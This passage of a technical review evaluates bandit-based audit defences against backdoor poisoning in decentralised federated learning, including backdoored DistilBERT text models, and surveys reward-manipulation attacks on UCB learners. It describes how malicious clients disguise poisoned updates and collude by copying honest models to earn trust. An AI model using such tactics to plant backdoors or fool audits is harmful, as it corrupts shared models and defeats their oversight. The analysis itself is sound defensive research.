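Small errors in the reward may be harmless. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) discusses algorithms that predict rewards with a linear model. If there is no limit on the model's error, the regret of standard versions grows in proportion to the length of the run. If the error stays small relative to the gaps between options, suitable versions keep logarithmic regret. In the example, an error of 0.1 in the malicious neighbour's favour would leave it far behind the others, while an error of 0.8 would put it first.

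### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary the exploration constant, c, in client or peer selection under attack. In their sensitivity tests, Pan and Tang varied the share of neighbours audited, the share merged and the trust threshold, but kept c at 0.5.

Khan and colleagues, whose brain tumour study had no attackers, don't give the value of the constant C in their formula. They compared their alternating schedule with one that chose the lowest-scoring collaborators in about 80% of rounds. The predicted and true areas of enhancing tumour overlapped more under the alternating schedule, with a score of 0.733 compared with 0.680 (1 would be a perfect match). The schedules also ranked collaborators differently, so we can't credit the gain to the amount of exploration.

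A direct test would need an audit budget well below the number of neighbours, since otherwise c has little effect on which neighbours are audited. It would also need a steady attacker and an honest client that does badly in its first audits. For each value of c, the experimenters could then measure how often the attacker's model enters the average and how many rounds the honest client is left out of it.

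## How the audited network performed against backdoors

Pan and Tang tested their defence in simulated networks of 20 clients, four of them defence nodes, over 15 rounds of training. They used a scale-free and a random-regular network, made 10%, 20% or 30% of the clients malicious, and averaged each result over three runs.

### Two tasks and a disguised backdoor

In the text task, DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model with 67 million parameters, sorts sentences from PubMed medical abstracts into five classes, such as background and conclusions. Pan and Tang used only 1,000 sentences for training, about 50 per client if they divided them evenly, and 1,000 for testing. In the image task, a network with 270,000 parameters learns to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign from the 39,209 training pictures in the GTSRB dataset.

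In both tasks, the malicious clients train a backdoor and then alter their updates to resemble honest ones in direction and length. Under the paper's example settings, however, a malicious update can still be several times as long as an honest one, which helps any defence that limits length, as FLAME does. The attackers use the same method in every round, so the experiments don't test how well the defence copes with clients that turn malicious later.

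The rival defences run on every honest client, while audits run only on the four defence nodes. Pan and Tang stress that their method therefore uses fewer resources. It also has an advantage over the rivals because the four nodes are assumed to be honest and ordinary clients give them 45% of the weight.

### Results with 30% of clients malicious

Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary inputs, then the attack success rate, both in per cent. "Planned" means that Pan and Tang placed the defence nodes using their placement rules, and "random" means that they chose the nodes at random.

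| Method | Text, scale-free | Text, random-regular | Images, scale-free | Images, random-regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.05 / 59.43 | 70.28 / 75.40 | 78.67 / 59.93 | 79.38 / 72.55 |
| Trimmed mean | 71.52 / 46.05 | 72.23 / 40.32 | 78.30 / 26.90 | 78.77 / 22.06 |
| FLAME | 62.12 / 12.07 | 62.34 / 7.08 | 73.71 / 9.88 | 72.81 / 13.68 |
| Audits, random placement | 69.06 / 28.77 | 70.13 / 26.93 | 84.18 / 12.72 | 85.82 / 11.13 |
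| Audits, planned placement | 70.72 / 9.90 | 68.76 / 19.29 | 85.03 / 4.12 | 85.70 / 5.01 |

On images, the network with planned audit placement let through the fewest backdoors and was about as accurate as the one with random placement. It was also 6 points more accurate than plain averaging, mostly because the attack lowers ordinary accuracy as well as planting backdoors. As the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 30%, plain averaging lost about 5 points of accuracy on images, while the audited networks lost almost none.

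The text results are mixed. On the random-regular network, the attack succeeded 19.29% of the time against planned audits but only 7.08% against FLAME. That gap is probably real, because it is large compared with the standard deviations across runs (5.24 and 1.47 points). But FLAME was less accurate than planned audits, by 6.4 points on that network and by 8.6 to 12.9 points in the other three settings. Someone who worries much more about the backdoor than about ordinary mistakes might still prefer FLAME on the random-regular network.

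A much simpler defence can be enough when there are few attackers. With 10% of clients malicious on the same text network, the trimmed mean held attack success to 4.24% with 72.42% accuracy, compared with 8.42% and 68.97% for planned audits. Krum was the weakest defence on images. With 30% of clients malicious, its attack success rates were 67.21% and 76.51%, slightly higher than with no defence, though the differences are within the noise.

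Low attack success rates on the text task are hard to interpret because an unpoisoned model also makes mistakes. A model that is wrong 30% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the four other classes, would put 7.5% of the triggered sentences in the attacker's class without any backdoor. The baseline may be lower than that, since planned audits reached 3.08% in one setting. It should be close to zero on the image task, which has 43 classes. Pan and Tang report no runs without attackers. Such runs would have shown this baseline and how much the defence reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking.

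They also define both measures for a single global model, which a decentralised network does not have, so the figures are presumably averages over clients. An average of 10% could mean that every client gives the attacker's answer to one triggered input in ten, or that one client in ten gives it every time.

### How much the results vary

The standard deviations are large for three runs. Under plain averaging, attack success on the random-regular image network was 72.55%, with a standard deviation of 21.87 points. With planned audits on the same network, it was 5.01%, with a standard deviation of 5.66 points.

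Pan and Tang's sensitivity analysis happens to repeat the settings used for the main text results, and the different numbers it reports are further evidence of noise. On the scale-free network, attack success under planned audits was 9.90% in the first set of runs and 14.03% in the second, where the standard deviation was 16.14 points. FLAME's 12.07% falls between the two, so it is unclear which method did better on that network.

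The attackers' positions may account for part of this spread. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *DBA-DFL* that when several clients carry out a backdoor attack together in a decentralised network, its success depends on how the attackers are distributed in the network. Three runs cover very few of the possible arrangements.

Pan and Tang's model of how a backdoor spreads supports the same conclusion. It treats the backdoor as an infection that each honest client partly damps. With their damping value of 0.3, each additional link separating a client from an attacker multiplies the upper bound on that client's long-run infection by 0.7. They ranked the clients by this bound and compared the ranking with the attack success measured under plain averaging. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.49 on text and 0.68 on images. If there are no ties,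 the model ordered about 75% of client pairs correctly on text and 84% on images.

### What the placement test isolates

The only ablation of the defence replaces planned placement with random placement, and it shows that placement can matter a great deal. On the scale-free text network, attack success was 18 to 21 points lower with planned placement than with random placement at all three shares of malicious clients. A gap this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

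On random-regular networks, which have no hubs to occupy, planned placement helped less. It lowered attack success on text by 6 to 9 points. On images it did slightly worse than random placement when 10% or 20% of clients were malicious, and better when 30% were. Planned placement can still ensure that every ordinary client on these networks has a defence node as a neighbour. If each client has five neighbours, four randomly placed defence nodes leave about four of the 16 ordinary clients without one.

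Both versions choose which neighbours to audit in the same way, so the comparison contains no information about the bandit.

The results don't isolate the effect of the audits, because much of the protection may come from the fixed weights at ordinary clients. Suppose an ordinary client has five neighbours, one of them a defence node and one malicious. Under plain averaging with equal weights, the malicious neighbour gets about 17% of the mixture. Under Pan and Tang's weights, the four neighbours that are not defence nodes share 5%, so the malicious one gets 1.25%. A control run with these weights but no audits would show how much of the drop in attack success depends on the audits.

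### How often the bandit had a choice

With a 90% audit share, the index matters only at defence nodes with ten or more neighbours, because nodes with fewer audit all of them. Pan and Tang do not list the number of neighbours per client in their settings, but the published results narrow it down for the random-regular network, where every client has the same number.

Pan and Tang describe four defence nodes as close to the minimum needed to cover the network, which is a clue to how many neighbours each client had. By a rough count, four is the usual minimum for a random-regular network of 20 clients when each has five to seven neighbours. With ten neighbours each, three nodes would nearly always be enough.

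The sensitivity analysis shows that each client had at least five neighbours. On the image task, the results changed when Pan and Tang audited 80% of the neighbours instead of 90%. With four neighbours or fewer, both percentages would round up to all of them, so the results would not have changed. Each client probably had fewer than ten neighbours. If so, the defence nodes audited every neighbour under the main settings, and the index had no effect on which neighbours were audited in either random-regular experiment.

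That inference assumes the compared runs used the same random seeds, and the same table shows they did. Its eight rows for the random-regular network form four pairs, and within each pair, merging 80% or 90% of the neighbours that passed gave the same accuracy, attack success and standard deviations to the last digit. Rounding explains this too, because with up to four passing neighbours, both shares round up to all of them. With five, they give four and five. Unless someone copied the rows by mistake, no defence node in these runs had more than four passing neighbours.

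The later draw, which picks models to merge in proportion to trust, therefore excluded nobody either. Under the main settings on this network, Pan and Tang's procedure in effect tested every neighbour, updated its trust score and averaged the models of all those above the threshold, which a defence that scores everyone does without a bandit.

The identical rows also put a lower limit on the smoothing factor α, which is missing from the settings. A neighbour that earns nothing at its first audit falls from 0.5 to 0.5(1 − α), which stays above the threshold of 0.4 unless α is at least 0.2. Each node audited at least five neighbours in the first round and at most four passed, so at least one failed immediately. If the code follows the published formula, α was therefore at least 0.2. A higher α makes trust react faster. If a neighbour with a trust score of 0.6 turns malicious, one of its poisoned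 models stays eligible for merging when α is 0.2, compared with three when α is 0.1.

In the scale-free network, the number of neighbours varies and the defence nodes sit at the hubs. Changing the merging share altered the image results there, so at least one defence node had five or more passing neighbours at some point. A large hub may well have had ten or more neighbours, but the index would still have removed only one of them per round.

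This also limits the savings in computation, which are Pan and Tang's reason for having an audit budget. A node that skips one of its ten or more neighbours saves at most 10% of its tests. Most of the saving comes from running tests at four clients instead of 20. On text, this made the method faster than defences that every client runs, but on images the running times hardly differed because training took most of the time.

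### Auditing a smaller share

The runs with an 80% audit share are the best evidence on the bandit, because a node with five to nine neighbours then has to leave one out of the audit. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the merging shares and trust thresholds that Pan and Tang tried.

| Task and network | 80% audited | 90% audited |
|---|---|---|
| Text, scale-free | 10.2 | 10.9 |
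| Text, random-regular | 20.7 | 20.1 |
| Images, scale-free | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| Images, random-regular | 4.5 | 7.8 |

Auditing fewer neighbours did not make the attack more successful, and on images the attack's success rate was slightly lower. The index may have picked the right neighbour to skip, or the choice may not have mattered. A node merges only models it has audited, so skipping a neighbour at random also keeps some poisoned models out. Without a comparison against random skipping, it is unclear which explanation is correct.

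Pan and Tang conclude that the defence does not need precise tuning. The accuracy results support this conclusion, staying between about 67% and 70% on text and between 84% and 87% on images. The attack success results support it less well, because the rate on images varied more than threefold, from 3.37% to 11.70%, and the runs are too noisy to tell how much of that comes from the settings. Pan and Tang kept the exploration constant at 0.5 throughout.

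### Local majorities and unusual data

Pan and Tang kept malicious clients below half of each defence node's neighbours, but real attackers need not respect that limit. Suppose each defence node has five neighbours and six of the other 19 clients are malicious, placed at random. Each defence node then has a 15% chance of having mostly malicious neighbours. If the four defence nodes are treated as independent, the chance that this happens to at least one is 48%. In this example, the experiments therefore leave out about half of the networks that random placement would produce, and these are the hardest to defend.

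*Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping* (2024) calls this situation, where an honest client has mostly malicious neighbours, a significant challenge for robust training in decentralised networks. In Pan and Tang's scheme, an ordinary client might withstand it because 95% of its mixture comes from itself and its defence neighbours. A defence node lacks this protection because it takes its whole model from its neighbours.

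The other limit concerns honest clients with unusual data. Pan and Tang expect that beyond some degree of non-IID data, no defence of this kind, including their own method and FLAME, can tell an extreme honest update from a malicious one. They don't estimate that threshold or vary how much the clients' data differ.

The first test could make such a mistake. A client trained on only a few kinds of traffic sign may assign most of its probability to those classes when given noise, and the test treats that confidence as a sign of a backdoor.

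### An experiment that would isolate the bandit

An experiment to measure what the bandit adds would vary how a node chooses whom to audit, while keeping the networks, defence nodes, attackers, tests and merging rule fixed. The audit budget would have to be tight, for example three of ten neighbours per round. The experiment would compare at least four rules: Pan and Tang's draw in proportion to the index, the same draw with c = 0, uniform random choice, and greedy choice of the highest trust scores. If the first two did no better than uniform choice, the trust record would be useless for selection. The difference between the first two would measure the effect of the exploration bonus.

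A tight budget can make the reward unreliable, because the node scores each neighbour against the others it audits in the same round. Even if most of its ten neighbours are honest, most of the three it audits may be malicious. The selection rule would then affect the quality of the scores as well as the choice of neighbours. A simulation can avoid this by computing the medians from tests of all ten neighbours and showing each rule only the rewards of the neighbours it chose.

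Greedy choice may do better than Pan and Tang expect. Every neighbour starts with a trust score of 0.5, so any that earns less than 0.5 at its first audit falls behind those the node has not yet audited. If none earns more than 0.5, a greedy node with a budget of three will have audited all ten neighbours by the fourth round. Repeating the runs with initial trust at 0 would show whether the bonus helps only when the starting value doesn't already encourage exploration.

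The experimenter should also check that c is in a range where it can affect the choice. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) tried several values of c in a UCB rule for selecting forecasting models. In the deterministic version, every value produced the same sequence of models, because the differences between the models' losses were far larger than the bonus.

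Three runs per rule would be too few. If attack success has a standard deviation of 8 points, as in several of Pan and Tang's text results, detecting a 5-point difference between two rules with 80% power takes about 40 runs of each. Testing every rule on the same networks with the same attacker positions would reduce that number. The comparison could use *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences in decentralised federated learning.

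## Attacks on the rewards of a UCB learner, and bandits built to resist them

A UCB rule chooses options based on the rewards it receives, so an attacker can mislead it by falsifying them. Bandit theorists' best-known result on such attacks is that changing very few rewards can make the learner choose a poor option almost every time. Whether this threatens a defence that selects clients depends on whose rewards a malicious client can change.

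### Steering UCB with a few false rewards

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) places an attacker between the learner and the arms. In each round, the attacker sees which arm the learner played and its reward, and can change the reward by any amount before the learner sees it. The attacker doesn't know the arms' true means. It tries to make the learner play one inferior arm, the target, in nearly all of T rounds while keeping the total size of the changes small.

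The attack leaves the target's rewards alone and lowers those of the other arms. Whenever the learner plays another arm i, the attacker subtracts just enough to ensure that

average of i ≤ average of the target − 2β − Δ₀

where β allows for sampling error and Δ₀ is an extra margin that the attacker chooses. The target now looks like the best arm, so UCB treats the others as inferior and plays each of them only about log T times. The attacker pays only in those rounds, so the cost also grows like log T. Raising the target's own rewards would be far more expensive. A successful attack makes the learner play the target in nearly every round, so the attacker would have to pay in nearly every round, at a cost proportional to T.

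In a simulation with two arms and 10⁷ rounds, the UCB learner played the worse arm 156 times without an attack and 10⁷ − 2 times with one. The attack does not change the reward from the first play of each arm, so it could have falsified only one of the two rewards from the better arm.

One altered reward can be enough. Suppose the target has a mean reward of 0, the better arm has a mean of 0.1, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1. The bonus used by Jun and colleagues is then 0.3√(ln t / N). After one honest reward of 0.1, the attacker changes the better arm's second reward to −2.1, which lowers its average to −1. The learner returns to this arm only when its bonus exceeds 1, which takes about 4.5 billion rounds with N = 2. A small exploration constant caused the same kind of wait for a neighbour with one bad audit.

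Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, uses these long waits to make the attack cheaper. Suppose the learner has played a better arm N times, and the attacker wants to keep it away from that arm until round T. The attacker has to lower the arm's average by about Δ + 3σ√(ln T / N), where Δ is the arm's true lead over the target and σ measures the noise. Over N plays, this costs

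NΔ + 3σ√(N ln T)

which is lowest when N is small. The best attack therefore makes large changes early, and its cost grows only like √(log T). If the attacker doesn't know T, it can deepen the cut by 10% each time the learner returns to the arm. By Zuo's bound, the learner then plays that arm at most 15 times in 10⁷ rounds.

Zuo also proved that no attack on UCB can do much better than this. The ε-greedy rule usually plays the arm with the best average but sometimes picks one at random. To attack it, someone must change the rewards by a total of order log T, because the random picks keep returning to the better arms however bad their averages look. Zuo concludes that UCB, despite its popularity, may be the easiest bandit algorithm to exploit.

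### What changes when scores are bounded

Jun and colleagues assume that the attacker can subtract any amount from a reward, and they note that bounded rewards need a new analysis. A defence that scores clients from 0 to 1 has bounded rewards, so a reward of −2.1 is impossible there.

If an attacker could set every honest client's score to 0 while a malicious client scored 0.1, the malicious client would lead by only 0.1. UCB1 would keep choosing each honest client until it had tried it about 2 ln T / 0.1² times. For T = 1,000 rounds, this is about 1,400 times, which is more than the number of rounds in the whole run. The attack would work eventually, but far too late to matter in most training runs. If the malicious client also scored 0, lowering the other clients' scores could never put it ahead.

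Pan and Tang's random draw offers further protection. In the earlier example with c = 0.5, cutting all five honest scores from 0.8 to 0 would raise the malicious neighbour's share of the draws from 8.1% to 19.6%, only slightly above its share under uniform choice. The attack would do more damage after the audit, because all the honest neighbours would fall below the trust threshold of 0.4 and the node would stop merging their models.

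### Whose rewards a malicious client can change

A malicious client is one of the arms, and what it controls directly is the model it sends. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, study a closer match to this situation. Each arm can alter its own reward whenever the learner plays it, and tries to be played as often as possible. The arms' changes over the whole run must stay within a total budget B. With K arms, the regret of UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling is then at most of order

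max(B, K ln T)

and no better bound is possible for these algorithms. They need no modification, and their regret per round still tends to zero as long as B grows more slowly than T.

Suppose a malicious client's honest score would be 0.1, while the other clients score 0.8. It has to add 0.7 to its score at every audit to match them, so a budget of 7 lasts for 10 audits. Its average then starts to fall, and the bandit treats it like any other poor arm. The learner loses 0.7 in each of those 10 audits, or 7 in total, which equals the budget.

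*Robust and Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2023) points out that the improvements in this model are fake and that the learner does not detect this. The difficulty is the budget, because a client that has learned to disguise its backdoor can do so at every audit, though the disguise may take extra training or weaken the backdoor. If the disguise adds 0.7 each time, the budget B grows in proportion to the number of audits, and the theorem allows regret to grow just as fast.

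Feng and colleagues also assume that an arm changes only its own reward. This assumption fails when a defence scores clients against one another. Pan and Tang's reward does this by measuring how far a client's test scores are from the median, in units of the typical distance. Suppose a node audits seven neighbours, and the three malicious ones send copies of one honest neighbour's model. Four of the seven models then have the same test scores, so those scores become the medians and the typical distance from them is zero. By the published formula, the other three honest neighbours are infinitely far from the median and receive no reward, while the copies look normal. The copies do no harm in that round, but the malicious clients gain trust they can use in a later attack.

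In practice, the effect would be weaker because the copies might be one round out of date and the tests add random noise. A minority of neighbours can still use the attack to lower the scores of honest ones. The collusion detector of the Four-Pronged Defence lets an attacker get an honest client flagged by copying its update, but the attacker loses as much trust as the client does, so a minority of attackers would struggle to discredit most honest clients this way.

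The theorems about attacks on UCB do not cover these cases either. Jun and colleagues' attacker sees which arm the learner has played and then sets that arm's reward exactly. A malicious client has to send its model without knowing which other neighbours the node will audit, and it can shift their scores only if the node audits it in the same round. The logarithmic bound on the total change to rewards therefore does not estimate what it takes to defeat a defence based on relative scores. Nobody seems to have proved a corresponding result for such a defence.

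| Setting | What the attacker can change | Limit on the attacker | Result for UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues | Any arm's reward, after seeing it | None, but changes have a cost | The target is played almost always, at a cost of order log T |
| Zuo | Any arm's reward, after seeing it | None, but changes have a cost | The same, at a cost of order √(log T) |
| Feng and colleagues | Each arm's own reward | Total budget B | Regret of order max(B, K ln T) |
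| Client selection with separate scores | The client's own score, through its model | Its ability to pass the tests | Feng and colleagues' bound, if the budget is limited and honest scores are stable |
| Client selection with relative scores | Its own score and, indirectly, those of others | The share of malicious clients audited together | No known theorem |

### Widening the confidence bound

A learner that knows how much corruption to expect can allow for it. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, consider an attacker who cannot alter rewards but can switch the arm the learner chose, so that it unknowingly receives another arm's reward. In a decentralised network, a similar attacker would intercept messages and deliver E's model under A's name.

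With about log T switches, an attacker can make UCB play a chosen target almost always, unless the target is the worst arm. A switch can only replace one genuine reward with another, so it can't make the other arms look worse than the worst arm really is. If the tests work and a malicious client has the lowest true score, this attack cannot promote it with so few switches.

Liu and Lai's defence, MOUCB, needs an upper limit A on the number of switches. It calculates how far those switches could have moved each arm's average and widens the confidence bound accordingly. The learner first plays every arm a set number of times, then always plays the arm with the highest widened bound. Its regret is at most of order max(log T, A).

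The same idea applies to scores between 0 and 1. If at most A of them are false, the average of N scores is off by at most A/N. With A = 5, the maximum error is 0.5 after 10 audits and 0.1 after 50. In a run of 15 rounds, even the average for a neighbour audited every time could be off by 0.33, nearly half the gap between 0.8 and 0.1. Wider bounds are therefore most useful when false scores are rare and the run is long. They don't help against a client that disguises every model it sends, because A then grows with every audit.

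### Fed-MoM-UCB: clients that play the bandit

Several papers with "federated" or "Byzantine" in their titles present algorithms for a different problem, in which the clients are the players and the arms are options such as products to recommend or radio channels to use. The attackers are players that send false reports about the arms.

*Federated Multi-Armed Bandits Under Byzantine Attacks* (Demirel, Yildirim and Tekin, 2022) presents a bandit algorithm called Fed-MoM-UCB. Every client tries the same K arms, but an arm's mean reward varies somewhat from client to client, and the server wants to find the arm with the best mean overall. In each phase, the clients play all the remaining arms equally often and report their averages. The server divides the clients into random groups, averages the reports within each group, and takes the median of the group averages. It eliminates an arm when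 its upper confidence bound is no higher than the lower confidence bound of the arm that currently looks best.

If two of 10 clients are malicious and the server forms five groups, the malicious clients can spoil at most two groups, so the median still lies within the range of the three clean groups' averages. To guarantee a clean majority, the server must know an upper limit λ, below one half, on the malicious share. Regret then grows like log T with probability at least 1 − δ, where the server chooses δ. This regret excludes arms whose gap from the best is below a margin slightly larger than ω, because the algorithm may never distinguish them from the best.

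Demirel and colleagues call ω unavoidable because recruiting more clients does not reduce it. If 20% of clients are malicious, a group can hold at most two clients if most groups are to be clean, so extra clients increase the number of groups but not their size. In their experiments, the clients' means for an arm have a standard deviation of only 0.01, yet ω is 0.139.

Most of that margin seems to come from the proof. If the clients' means are normally distributed and 20% of a large group are malicious, the malicious clients can shift the median by only 0.32 standard deviations, or about 0.003, by sending extreme values. If they raised one arm's median and lowered another's, they could hide a gap of about 0.006, far less than 0.139.

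The experiments compare Fed-MoM-UCB with Fed2-UCB, which averages all reports. In one experiment, the malicious 20% of clients report 0 to 0.1 for the three best arms and 0.9 to 1 for the other seven. The best arm has a true mean of 0.95, but averaging gives it an estimate of about 0.77, lower than the 0.79 it gives an arm with a true mean of 0.75. Fed2-UCB settles on a bad arm, while Fed-MoM-UCB eliminates all seven of the worse arms.

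In a milder attack, the malicious clients falsify only their reports on the three best arms. Fed2-UCB still worked when 20% of clients were malicious, with lower regret than Fed-MoM-UCB, but it failed at 25%. The same arithmetic explains the failure, because the best arm's estimate falls from 0.77 to 0.725, below that of the arm with a true mean of 0.75. A server that averages reports may show no sign of trouble until the malicious share passes a threshold like this.

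*Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits* (Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that does not require knowing what share of clients is malicious, as long as it is below one half. The server combines the clients' reports using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The regret bound is much weaker, growing roughly like T^(3/4), and the proof requires honest clients to draw their available choices from the same distribution.

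### DeMABAR: sharing results without a server

*Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2026) presents DeMABAR, an algorithm in which players exchange results directly with their neighbours. It deals with two threats: an adversary may falsify the rewards that players observe, by a total amount C, or Byzantine players may send their neighbours false reports.

Training proceeds in epochs, each about four times as long as the last. In each epoch, a player tries each arm roughly 1/Δ² times, where Δ is its current estimate of that arm's gap from the best one. At the end, it collects its neighbours' averages for each arm, discards a share of the highest and lowest values, and averages the rest to get new estimates. The parameter α sets the share discarded at each end.

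DeMABAR never permanently eliminates an arm. False rewards can make a good arm look bad for an epoch, but the player tries it again in the next one and estimates its gap from new data. A given amount of corruption can cause only half as many extra plays of bad arms in each later epoch as in the one before.

The guarantee depends on how many of a player's neighbours the adversary can corrupt. If the share is at most α, with α below one half, C does not appear in the regret bound at all. If the share is larger, the bound gains a term of order

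C / ((1 − 2α) v)

where v is the size of the smallest neighbourhood. Regret then grows in proportion to the corruption, but the players share the damage. Against Byzantine players, the algorithm needs to know an upper limit α on their share among each honest player's neighbours, again below one half. All players must also face the same arms with the same mean rewards.

The theory is meant for long runs. In a 50,000-round run with ten arms, ten players who all communicate and α = 1/3, the published constants make the first epoch last about 21,000 rounds.

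Hu and colleagues compared DeMABAR with other methods, including the one in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhu, Koppel and colleagues, 2023). In that method, each player ignores neighbours that have tried an arm too few times, trims the remaining reports, and runs UCB on the result. If each player has at most f Byzantine neighbours and f is known, no honest player does worse than under UCB1. The honest players' total regret is strictly lower if each has at least 3f + 1 neighbours. These guarantees cover false messages but not falsified rewards. In the tests, the method's regret grew almost in proportion to time when the adversary corrupted every player's rewards.

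DeMABAR did better than its rivals in that test. But in a small network with two Byzantine players, a method without communication between players did about as well. Players who ignore all messages can't be misled by them, so cooperation is worthwhile only if its benefit outweighs that risk. Hu and colleagues expect it to do so in larger networks.

These methods could help with client selection if several defence nodes pooled their audits of the same neighbours. The nodes would be the players and the neighbours the arms, and trimming would limit the effect of false audit results from a malicious node. Trimming would not help against a backdoored model that passes every honest node's tests.

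### Blocking peers that give bad advice

Some multi-agent bandits come closer to client selection because the agents also decide whom to trust. In *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020) study n honest and m malicious agents. Each honest agent explores its own subset of about K/n of the K arms. It occasionally asks a random peer to recommend an arm, then tries that arm in place of one of its weaker ones.

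If every agent is honest, recommendations of the best arm spread through the group, and each agent's regret falls from order K log T / Δ to order (K/n) log T / Δ. A single malicious agent that recommends arms at random cancels this benefit, because its recommendations eventually lead every honest agent to explore every arm.

Vial and colleagues therefore have agents block peers. If an agent tries a recommended arm and it does not become its most-played arm in the next phase, the agent ignores the recommender for a while. A block that starts in phase 10 lasts until phase 100, one that starts just after that lasts until about phase 10,000, and the next until about phase 10⁸. Early blocks are short because honest agents also make mistakes at first. Later ones are so long that a malicious agent can give only a few more bad recommendations. When every agent can contact every other, regret is at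 most of order

(m + K/n) log T / Δ

With 100 arms, 25 honest agents and 10 malicious ones, m + K/n is 14, compared with 100 for an agent working alone. In simulations with these numbers, blocking cut regret by more than half. The bound holds however the malicious agents behave, even if they collude or build up credibility before giving bad advice.

The paper describes choosing whom to block as a second exploration problem. Blocking a peer after bad advice is like playing a poor arm less often, and unblocking it is like exploring. Long blocks keep malicious agents out but may also cut off an honest agent that knows the best arm.

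That mistake can do much more harm in a sparser network. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2022) applies the same rule to honest agents arranged in a line, all linked to one malicious agent. The malicious agent recommends a mediocre arm to an agent that knows only bad ones. Its honest neighbour, which still knows only bad arms, then recommends one of them. This looks like poor advice compared with the mediocre arm, so the agent blocks its honest neighbour, and the best arm can no longer pass along the line. The malicious agent repeats the attack further along just as the block ends. In the published construction, one block lasts until phase 66,564 and the next until about phase 4.4 billion. The time until the best arm reaches the last agent grows doubly exponentially with the length of the line, and until then that agent's regret grows almost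 in proportion to time.

The remedy is to block a peer only if its recommended arm does badly and the agent's own choice of best arm has not changed recently. An agent that has just changed its mind is in no position to judge others. With this rule, the 2022 paper proves a regret bound of order

(K/n + d) log T / Δ

where d is the number of malicious agents directly linked to the agent in question. In the long run, malicious agents elsewhere in the network do it no harm. The honest agents must form a connected network, and at least one of them must have the best arm in its own share.

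In simulations on random networks, the new rule did better than no blocking at every link density tested. The old rule could do worse than no blocking when each pair of agents had a link with probability 1/2, and worse than agents working alone when that probability was 1/4.

An agent in these models can check a recommendation by playing the arm and observing its true reward, whereas a client that merges a neighbour's model sees only a test score. The proofs therefore don't carry over to federated learning, but a failure like the one on the line could occur there. Early in training, a client's own model is poor and its trust scores are based on few audits, so a strict threshold may cut links between honest clients. Waiting until the scores settle would reduce that risk. The growing blocks would need adjusting for short runs, since squaring the round number makes a block in round 4 of a 15-round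 run permanent.

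## PULSE, ABPS and SAGE: peer selection that may choose nobody

A client that distrusts all its neighbours can still train alone, but most selectors do not offer that choice. UCB1 always plays some arm, MAB-RFL picks a random group when its draws leave nobody, and Pan and Tang do not say what a defence node does when every neighbour fails. PULSE, ABPS and SAGE, all from 2026, include abstaining among the actions they compare. They address negative transfer, in which merging a model from an honest peer with very different data can leave a client worse off than training alone. All three score peers on the receiver's own data, but none of the papers tests its system against attackers.

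### PULSE: contact nobody when every index is negative

*PULSE* (Campana, Salami and colleagues, 2026) describes a peer selector for wearable devices whose owners meet by chance. Each device's model has an encoder, which turns sensor readings into 64 numbers, and a small head, which turns those numbers into a prediction. When device i meets others, it can send its head to one of them, j. Device j works out how the head should change to fit j's data and returns that gradient. Device i computes a gradient for the same head on its own data, and the cosine between the two gradients is their agreement, a. If a is positive, a small step in j's direction should also reduce i's error.

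Device i keeps a utility U for each peer, which plays the part of a trust score:

U_new = 0.8 U_old + 0.2 a

The peer's gradient, rescaled to the length of i's own, then gets a weight of 0.5 × max(U, 0) × max(a, 0) in the update, where U is the peer's utility before the contact. A peer therefore influences the update only if both its record and its current gradient agree with i's data. If utilities start at 0, the first contact only tests the peer and has no influence on the update. A peer with a steady agreement of 0.5 never gets more than 12.5% of the weight.

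The index for choosing a peer is

U + β √(ln(2 + s) / (1 + n))

where s counts the device's earlier opportunities to choose and n its earlier contacts with that peer. Choosing nobody has a fixed index of 0. The device takes the highest index, so it contacts someone only if at least one peer's index is positive.

The table follows a device that keeps meeting one peer whose agreement is always −0.5, with β = 0.25 as in the experiments.

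| Opportunity | Earlier contacts | Utility | Bonus | Index | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.208 | 0.208 | Contact |
| 2 | 1 | −0.100 | 0.185 | 0.085 | Contact |
| 3 | 2 | −0.180 | 0.170 | −0.010 | Nobody |
| 4 | 2 | −0.180 | 0.183 | 0.003 | Contact |
| 5 | 3 | −0.244 | 0.167 | −0.077 | Nobody |

The peer's score drops below zero after two contacts. The device contacts it a third time almost at once, then at opportunities 45, 1,065 and about 51,000. Milder conflict takes much longer to detect. At an agreement of −0.05, the device makes about 120 contacts before it first declines one. A peer whose gradients are irrelevant, with an agreement of 0, never scores below zero. Fixing the no-contact option at zero assumes that a contact uses no energy, but Campana and colleagues measured about 27 millijoules for the device that starts an exchange. A small positive threshold would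 make the device decline contacts that are not worth their energy.

They report no runs with any other value of β. At β = 1, the peer in the table would first drop below zero after 12 contacts.

PULSE reportedly makes 80 to 94% fewer exchanges than a method that averages models with every device in reach. The detailed counts give a wider range. The reduction was 87 to 94% when contacts were frequent or came from a real Bluetooth trace, and 58 to 76% when they were sparse. Most of the reduction comes from choosing nobody. In one simulation, ten devices ran for a day with each pair in contact about 10% of the time. If links formed independently, contacting one peer at every opportunity would have produced roughly 26,000 exchanges. PULSE made 3,000 to 3,500, so by this estimate it chose nobody at nearly nine in ten opportunities.

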